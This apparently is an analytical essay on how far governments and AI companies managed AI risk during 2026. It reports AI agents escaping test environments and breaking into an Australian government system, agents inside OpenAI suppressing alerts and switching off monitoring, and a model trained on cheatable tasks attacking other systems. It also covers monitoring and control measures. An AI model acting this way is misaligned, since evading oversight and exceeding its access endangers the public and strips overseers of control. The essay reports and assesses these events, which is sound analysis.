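Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it often received hoaxes. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, says that the time between finding a weakness in a system and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. With daily checks, a warning that arrives at a random time will wait 12 hours on average. OpenAI's warning waited almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm that the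 weakness was real.

The breach also shows that a lack of reported incidents can be weak evidence that none have happened. In early September, Australians had heard no reports of an AI agent breaking into a government system, although one had done so eleven weeks earlier. The officials who would have raised the alarm didn't know about it. If incidents take about three months to come to light, the reports made during a summer are a poor guide to what happened in it.

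After the review, Marles said Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world and people should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's protections, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. He had read the full report and may be right, but the government had not published it, apparently for national security reasons, so the public had to take his word for it. A minister would probably say something similar even if the protections were mediocre. The same article quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking who would do the independent testing and how anyone would know they were capable.

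### Did the companies get better at it?

The second escape by an OpenAI model, on 20 September, is mixed evidence, because the company had become better at noticing escapes than at preventing them. A monitoring system caught this one, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, whereas in July OpenAI had found out only after the damage was done. The company also built a central control that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and disconnected its models from the internet when training resumed on 1 October. But the escape happened a month after OpenAI had announced stronger barriers.

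Better monitoring helps only as long as the models can't interfere with it. In his lawsuit, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research showing that more capable models were harder to supervise. Bonta has an interest in making the company look bad, but here he was citing its own publications.

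Anthropic's safeguards had failed too. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had also been creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

Anthropic has some evidence that its precautions work. It suspected that models learn to behave badly from training tasks that they can pass by cheating, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic then tested several of its public models in the same simulations, and none behaved as badly. This suggests that removing these tasks from training makes models safer. But Anthropic was testing its own products in simulations, and its models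 had already taken unauthorized actions in the real world.

The companies published reports on their failures, changed their procedures and, in OpenAI's case, stopped the next escape sooner. A defender could compare them to the early airlines, which investigated their accidents and became safer. This is a good argument if later failures are about as harmful as the early ones. The Medicare breach was minor, as Australia's prime minister has said, and people can learn from such breaches, but they may not get the chance to learn from the first failure of a much more capable system.

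### What an informed person could reasonably have believed

The claim about awareness had the most support of the three. By December 2026, an informed person could reasonably have believed that the leading companies and several governments knew AI agents could break into computer systems without being asked to. That person had less reason to think that most governments had considered the possibility of losing control of far more capable systems.

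People had reason to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to manage AI risk, since both had delayed work that mattered to them. They had less reason to expect this effort to continue once it became more expensive, because few laws required it. Governments had also begun to try, but most of the measures they had announced were recent, voluntary or not yet in effect.

Reasonable beliefs about the companies' ability to contain their agents changed during 2026. In May, someone who knew that companies tested their agents in isolated environments, and had heard of no escapes, could reasonably have thought this testing was safe. Their position was much like that of people who relied on the pandemic preparedness rankings in January 2020. After the disclosures of July and August, anyone who followed the news should have changed their mind. By December they could reasonably believe that the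 companies had become better at detecting escapes, but not that the companies could reliably prevent them.

Confidence in one claim can't make up for doubt about another. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 95% chance that the authorities know of the danger, a 70% chance that they are really trying to manage it if they know, and a 30% chance that they are able to if they are trying. The chance that all three are true is then about 20%. If news of another pause makes this person certain that the authorities are trying, the figure rises only to about 29%. If they instead learn something that doubles their estimate of ability, it rises to about 40%. Much of the encouraging news in the autumn of 2026 was about effort, so it was less reason for reassurance than it may have seemed.

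This record doesn't show why anyone believed that authorities would manage AI risk. In August, an Australian could wrongly think that no AI agent had broken into a government system without any wish for comfort, because OpenAI had not yet shared the information it had. The prime minister was wrong for the same reason.

A motivated belief can be true. Imagine someone in Britain who feels helpless about AI and decides, without looking into it, that government scientists must be testing the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute does test them, so the belief is correct. But they would have believed this even if the institute had never existed, and they might still believe it if the government closed the institute.
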